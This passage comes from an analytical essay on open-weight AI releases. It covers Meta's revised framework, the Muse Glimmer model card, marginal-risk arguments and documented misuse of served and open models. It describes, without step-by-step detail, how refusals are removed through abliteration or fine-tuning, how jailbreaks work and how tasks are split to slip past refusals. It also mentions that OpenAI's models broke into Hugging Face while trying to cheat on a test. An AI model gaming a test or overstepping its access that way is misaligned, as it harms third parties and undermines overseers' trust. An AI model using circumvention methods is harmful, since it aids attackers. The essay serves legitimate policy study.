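It can also be unclear which company is responsible for a model's safety. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Muse Glimmer as a trial service, states that the model was built to a third party's requirements and refers readers to the third party's model card, where Meta advises customers to do their own testing. Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

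### How Meta's framework changed

Meta published its first framework in February 2025. A change log in the second version records what the company altered in April 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for high or critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat | The model would "substantially contribute to" a threat |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
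| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to moderate or lower risk | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta's new test is stricter, so more models should qualify as high or critical risk. A model now need only contribute substantially to a threat, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. The old test required a model to uniquely enable the threat, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor.

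Meta may now proceed at every level if it can show that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new responses sound more permissive, but the practical change may be smaller than the wording suggests. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first version already allowed Meta to mitigate a model's dangerous capabilities before an external release, and Meta would stop development only if it could not mitigate a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe.

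For open models, however, "Deploy with mitigations" requires Meta to find a mitigation that keeps working after other people have the weights, a problem that "Do not release" avoided. Meta published the new wording in the same week as its safety report on Muse Spark, a model the company serves itself, but the timing does not show that one led to the other.

Meta also published more about Muse Glimmer's dangerous capabilities than it generally had for its Llama models. The card gives scores from six chemistry and biology tests.

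### What Meta requires before an open release

According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models offered through an API, but the tests differ. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can send prompts and use automated jailbreaks. For an open-weight release, it also considers attackers who can train the model further.

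Meta says it will train a model in the relevant dangerous subjects before releasing its weights, to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. It also plans to update its published safety report if it moves a model from closed to open release. These commitments are useful because they address what a model can still do after tampering.

Meta's conditions for releasing a more dangerous model still rely heavily on refusals. For example, it says a model above moderate risk should refuse or otherwise respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when the model is under attack, so a model could meet it even if a jailbreak obtained unsafe answers to 60% of the questions. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater.

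The framework does not specify whether the attacks in this test include fine-tuning or abliteration. Meta generally requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the type of release, so the test should include both. Ordinary refusal training would then almost certainly fail, and Meta could not publish a high-risk model until somebody developed a much more durable safeguard. If the test leaves them out, a model could pass and users could remove its refusals on the day of release.

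Meta first tests a model's cybersecurity risk with simple hacking puzzles, allowing ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower without running harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and will not deploy it until the harder tests are complete.

An attacker with a private copy can try more than ten times. If a model has a 75% chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance within 50 attempts is 1 − 0.25⁵, or 99.9%, though the real gain would probably be smaller. Ten attempts are reasonable for an initial check, but the harder tests may still be worthwhile for a model that stays just below the limit, particularly if Meta plans to publish its weights.

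### Lower thresholds for open models

In the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a somewhat lower level of capability than a served one, because a provider can reduce some of a served model's risk through monitoring and account bans.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users who rely on ready-made jailbreaks, developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's.

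One proposal would base the capability threshold on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a country with strong cybersecurity and careful checks on DNA orders can tolerate a more capable model than a country without them. This approach is hard to apply to open weights because people in both countries can download the same file.

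The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose the danger threshold for a served model is a score of 60 on some test, an open model scores 50 as released, and further training would add 15 points. The developer could train the model and compare its new score of 65 with the original threshold, or lower the threshold to 45 for open models tested without further training. The model fails under both methods, since 65 is above 60 and 50 is above 45.

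Tse and colleagues recommend both testing the worst case and lowering the threshold. Testing the worst case requires a good estimate of what attackers could achieve, while lowering the threshold requires a guess about it. Using both could count the effects of further training twice, although a lower threshold also allows for the lack of monitoring.

They then sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
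|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even for modified versions without refusals | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with mitigations by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable danger | Suspend or postpone the release |

The green zone's condition is the most useful part for assessing unpatchable jailbreaks, because it requires the developer to consider versions of the model without refusals. A high refusal rate would not be enough to put a dangerous model in this zone.

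A developer may also discover after release that a model belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues concede that "open-weight release cannot be reversed", so the wider ecosystem has to respond. For example, hosting platforms might remove copies and defenders might prepare for attacks.

Z.ai applied part of this approach when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing the weights. The framework presents that release as an example but does not state which zone the model was in, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment found GLM-5.3 safe enough to publish even if its refusals were removed, as the green zone requires.

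### Duties under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, carry out adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. The systemic risk category is meant for models that could cause large-scale harm.

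A developer can evaluate and attack its own model before release equally well whether or not it plans to publish the weights. Reporting incidents is harder once the weights are public, because the developer may never hear about harm involving a private copy. Cybersecurity measures against the theft of unpublished weights cannot protect weights that anyone may download.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the Code if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that trains an open model to be much better at hacking could therefore take on a provider's duties. Abliteration is a less clear case, since it adds no knowledge but may increase the risk. Even if abliteration qualified, a regulator would have to find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the model anonymously.

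Tse and colleagues say it remains unsettled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes.

### Examining Meta's claim about Muse Glimmer

Meta's claim that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats rests mainly on six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving in chemistry and biology. Meta compared the model with the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models mentioned above and with the much larger Kimi K3.

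Muse Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3 on all six tests, by 1.7 to 17.4 percentage points. The gap was smallest on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where Muse Glimmer scored 80.2%. Muse Glimmer beat both smaller models on that test and on the WMDP biology questions.

Comparing Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3 favors Meta, because few people have the hardware to run Kimi K3, while a compressed version of Muse Glimmer runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 are fairer comparisons because they are about the same size as Muse Glimmer. Its largest lead over the better of the two was 4.4 points, which supports Meta's view that Muse Glimmer adds little in chemistry and biology.

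Meta published the model at full precision and in two compressed versions, but does not specify in the card which one it used for these tests. This probably matters little, since Meta reports that compression lowered average scores on 15 common tests by no more than 1%.

Meta also doesn't state in the card whether the version it tested still refused harmful requests. According to its framework, Meta typically assesses capabilities using a model without safety mitigations. The model scored 86.5% on the WMDP biology questions, which suggests that refusals did not interfere much with that test, whichever version Meta used.

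Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which concerns the larger model, for details of its methods. The Muse Glimmer card itself describes no attempt to fine-tune the model towards dangerous capabilities or to abliterate it. Meta also assessed the obstacles that limit real attackers and again rated the risk moderate or lower, but the card gives no scores for this assessment.

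The evidence is weaker for hacking and for loss of control, meaning the risk that people could no longer oversee or stop an AI system. Meta marks both ratings as "inferred", reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first version of Muse Spark, which received the same ratings. But a model that is weaker overall can still be good at hacking, and the card includes no hacking test.

The inference also applies the rating of a served model, Muse Spark, to an open one, Muse Glimmer. Under Meta's framework, the cybersecurity assessment of an open-weight release should include fine-tuning, because attackers can fine-tune the model too, but the assessment of a served model without a fine-tuning service does not have to include it. Muse Spark's rating may therefore not cover attackers who fine-tune the model, the kind that matters most for Muse Glimmer.

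Meta's framework did not require it to apply its stricter procedure to Muse Glimmer. The framework covers "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if it is more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, if it matches a model Meta has already found dangerous without mitigations, or if its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta said Muse Glimmer did not qualify because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, and that it assessed the model anyway as a precaution.

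That definition does not depend on whether Meta will publish the weights. A company could serve its strongest model under close supervision and publish a weaker one without a worst-case test, even though strangers can modify only the published model. Meta could have tested the hacking rating directly by fine-tuning Muse Glimmer on hacking exercises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

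## Does the difference between open and served models matter in practice?

Part of Meta's case for releasing Muse Glimmer was that people could already download similar models. If people can get the same harmful help elsewhere, one more unpatchable model may matter little. Opponents of special rules for open models add that attackers also misuse served models, that few people can run the largest open models, and that defenders need open models too.

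All of this is partly true. How much the difference between open and served models matters depends on the kind of misuse and on how long attackers would otherwise have to wait for the same help.

### What a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked what risks open models add beyond those already posed by served models, web search and other tools. They proposed six steps for analysing any kind of misuse: identify the attackers and their resources, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties.

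They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information is also on the internet. A study that doesn't compare the model with the internet may be right about the danger, but it hasn't shown that open models increase it.

In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person.

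The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is outdated, as GLM-5.3's browser exploits show. Even before that model's release, Lawfare reported that open models were helping expert users find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks faster, although the models could not run a whole campaign just from being asked.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, also based its analysis on marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, other technologies, and weights that were already public. In July 2024, it recommended that the government watch for risks from open models but not restrict the weights of systems available at the time (NTIA, 2024).

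NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also saw a problem with waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models after release, and evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive too late to matter. CAISI's public assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, arrived too late to affect that decision.

The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk add up, as OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn. How small an increase looks depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Comparing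 new models only with existing ones makes the growing total easier to overlook, which GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls a "boiling frog" effect.

An open-weight model stays available after its safeguards are removed, so the next developer can cite it to argue that its own release adds little risk. Each release can therefore raise the baseline against which later releases are judged, and this is harder to reverse than it would be with served models.

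Comparing every model with a 2023 baseline also counts help that people can already get against a new release, even though withholding that release might prevent very little harm. Developers could report both comparisons, but Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline.

### Misuse of served models

Attackers already use served models in serious crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

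Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data from about 200 of its customers. Separately, a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to research cited by Lawfare.

Some attackers do not need a jailbreak. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes criminals who split a malicious task into harmless-looking requests, spread these over several sessions or models, and put the code together themselves. Refusal training does little to stop this on either open or served models.

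But a provider can study misuse of a served model and respond to it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about their users' activity. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

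The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. About 69% of users sought help developing attack tools. Only 6.5% used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into, but these users scored nearly ten points above the average. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the kinds of activity associated with high scores.

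Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because they leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, the data also cannot show how much misuse its safeguards prevent. But the developer of an open model could not do even a study this limited on private copies of the model.

Bans also have limits, because someone who loses an account can steal an API key, open a new account or switch to an open model. Anthropic reports that an attacker in the ShinyHunters operations used a stolen API key to carry out further attacks for about three weeks. A provider's control still makes misuse slower and riskier for the attacker.

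### How long a patch keeps its value

If a provider patches a jailbreak, attackers lose access to whatever the served model could do for them until an open model can do the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay for cyberattacks in July 2026. It found that the leading open models trailed the best served ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

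| Test | Open model | Served model with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. The estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

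AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models' safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times.

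Suppose that an open model catches up *L* months after a served model's release, and that the provider patches a jailbreak *d* months after that release. The patch then denies attackers the model's skills for about

*L* − *d* months

If open models trail served ones by four to seven months, a provider that patches a jailbreak after one month gets three to six months of protection. If the patch takes five months, a comparable open model may already be available, and attackers can remove its refusals instead of looking for a new jailbreak.

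This is a simplification, because some people who lose access to a served model will not bother to find an open one, so the patch still stops them after *L* months. Each more capable served model also starts a new period in which attackers cannot get its capabilities from an open model. During that period, which AISI calls a window for defenders to prepare, software companies can use the served model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

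AISI cautioned that the lag might change, because two served models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances it had ever measured. The Decoder reported that in the July test of Kimi K3 on exploits, the leading US models averaged 76.2% and K3 scored far lower. CAISI's September finding on GLM-5.3 suggests that open developers then quickly narrowed at least this part of the gap.

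None of these results measures how far open models trail served models in biology, so a patch that prevents help with a biological weapon could stay useful for much longer than a patch against hacking, or for less time.

### Who can run the largest models

The most capable open models are too large to run on ordinary computers, which may keep many people from misusing them. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Authorities could ask the owners of those data centres to stop hosting a dangerous model, but they may never find a small model on somebody's laptop.

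Only one person needs the skill and equipment to remove a large model's safeguards and offer the result to others. A start-up already sells a less restricted service built on GLM-5.3. Taking the files off the main platforms may not stop them spreading. In 2023, the French developer Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another, so no single company can withdraw them.

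Hosted copies can be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus. A company hosting a copy with its refusals removed might charge more, but removing refusals does not by itself make a model more expensive to run.

Attackers who depend on a host also leave records there, which the police may be able to demand. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish companies that offer particular models from those that rent out general-purpose machines. A company that offers a particular model knows its customers are using it, so the developer can ask the company to monitor how that model is used. A company that rents out machines may not know that a customer is running a language model.

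A model's size therefore gives some protection against people who need a ready-made service, if somebody polices those services, but little against an organised group that can rent its own machines.

### What defenders gain

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out what intruders had done on its servers from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried using leading served models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

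Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and the credentials mentioned in the log stayed in-house. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model they can run on their own machines ready before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but weaker evidence that removing refusals does, because Hugging Face named Z.ai's original GLM-5.2 and did not mention modifying it. If open models start refusing such work as often as served ones do, more defenders may want versions without refusals, as researchers at Cracken AI did with Kimi K2.

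Providers of served models can also make exceptions for defenders. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that verifies security professionals so that they can continue work that could serve either attack or defence. Such a programme might have prevented Hugging Face's problem if the company had joined beforehand, but it would not have kept the credentials on the company's own machines.

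The multi-company open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026, makes a broader version of this argument. It says that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect and simulate attacks. It also predicts that safety will improve when many outsiders can examine a model and fix its weaknesses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed both claims in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending people against that virus would take years even if everything went well.

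A software company that finds a flaw can often send its customers a fix within days, although many will install it late. Nobody can develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine that fast. Evidence that open models help people investigate computer break-ins therefore does not show that they would help people defend against a biological attack.

Some protection against a biological attack can come from outside the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that policymakers focus too much on safeguards in models and overlook businesses such as synthetic biology services, which control access to dangerous ingredients. A company that makes DNA to order can reject a dangerous sequence even if the customer got it from a model that doesn't refuse requests. But these checks only work if the attacker needs such a supplier, and Amodei worries that widely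 available materials might be enough.

### What the letter and Amodei ask for

The letter started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Fortune (2026) described it as a warning to Washington against excessive restrictions. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". They support evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They argue that served models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them and a few large providers create single points of failure. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because the agents responsible belonged to a company that keeps its strongest models closed.

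Amodei agrees with much of the letter. In a post for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never advocated a ban. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argues that this would protect US AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

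He instead proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He wants to use the results to determine whether openness adds to the risk and whether developers can reduce it.

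Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports to China and action against companies that train models on large amounts of other developers' output. His main reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful models for war or repression, which they could do without publishing the weights. Both measures would hinder some of Anthropic's competitors.

Neither side wants a ban and both accept testing, so their positions are closer than they appeared in the public debate. They differ mainly over how much evidence governments should have before acting. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a served model but much riskier for open weights, because nobody can recall them once the harm appears.

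Mandatory testing would solve this problem only if testers first removed an open model's refusals. Measurements of the safety gap have shown that a test of the unmodified model could miss most of its dangerous capability. Amodei's post does not specify whether testers should remove refusals, or what result should prevent a release. He says that testing would also have to be global to be effective, so it would need China's cooperation.

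### Documented harm

The clearest confirmed harm from open models is sexual images of people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents by 2023 in which people used open image models to make them. Older software could produce such images too, but once someone fine-tunes a model for this purpose and shares it, people without technical skills can use it.

These cases show that tampering with open weights can do lasting harm to real people, but not how much harm language models without refusals have caused. Making these images is itself the harm, while someone who gets instructions for an attack still has to carry it out.

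| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm with open models | Sexual images of real people | Modified image models have harmed people |
| Confirmed harm with served models | Espionage and extortion with the help of Claude | Attackers can get useful help despite a provider's safeguards |
| Demonstration | PromptLock, an early program for AI-assisted ransomware | Such an attack is technically possible |
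| Claim by a user | A person in a pro-ISIS chat room who said they had researched an attack with an "uncensored" model | Some people want to use these models for violence |

SentinelOne reports growing interest in open models among criminals, who like having more control, facing fewer restrictions and sending less information to a provider. It expects the more advanced groups to run their own models eventually. It bases this forecast partly on demonstrations such as PromptLock, which it calls clumsy.

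The quality of the models' help has also limited what criminals can do. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found that even the best attack scripts from uncensored models had important parts that did not work properly, and that the worst would not run. The company, which sells security services, concluded that such models can save experts time but cannot make up for a beginner's lack of skill. Developers on criminal forums were looking for specialists to fine-tune models on malware and descriptions of exploits. Newer open models such as GLM-5.3 may need less of this fine-tuning.

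The model behind an attack is easy to misidentify. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google found a toolkit sold on the dark web as a purpose-built AI for hacking relied on public models, including Gemini. Hugging Face did not initially know whether its intruder was using a jailbroken served model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI later said that its models had broken in while trying to cheat on a test, so the incident is not an example of harm from an open model stripped of its safeguards.

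Published cases probably understate the misuse of open models relative to served ones. Anthropic can describe attacks that used Claude because it has records of what its customers asked. When somebody uses a private copy of an open model, the developer has no such records, and the victim may see only the finished malware or email. Investigators could still identify the model without a provider's logs if they seized the computer it ran on, or if they found malware that contains the model or calls it on the attacker's own server.
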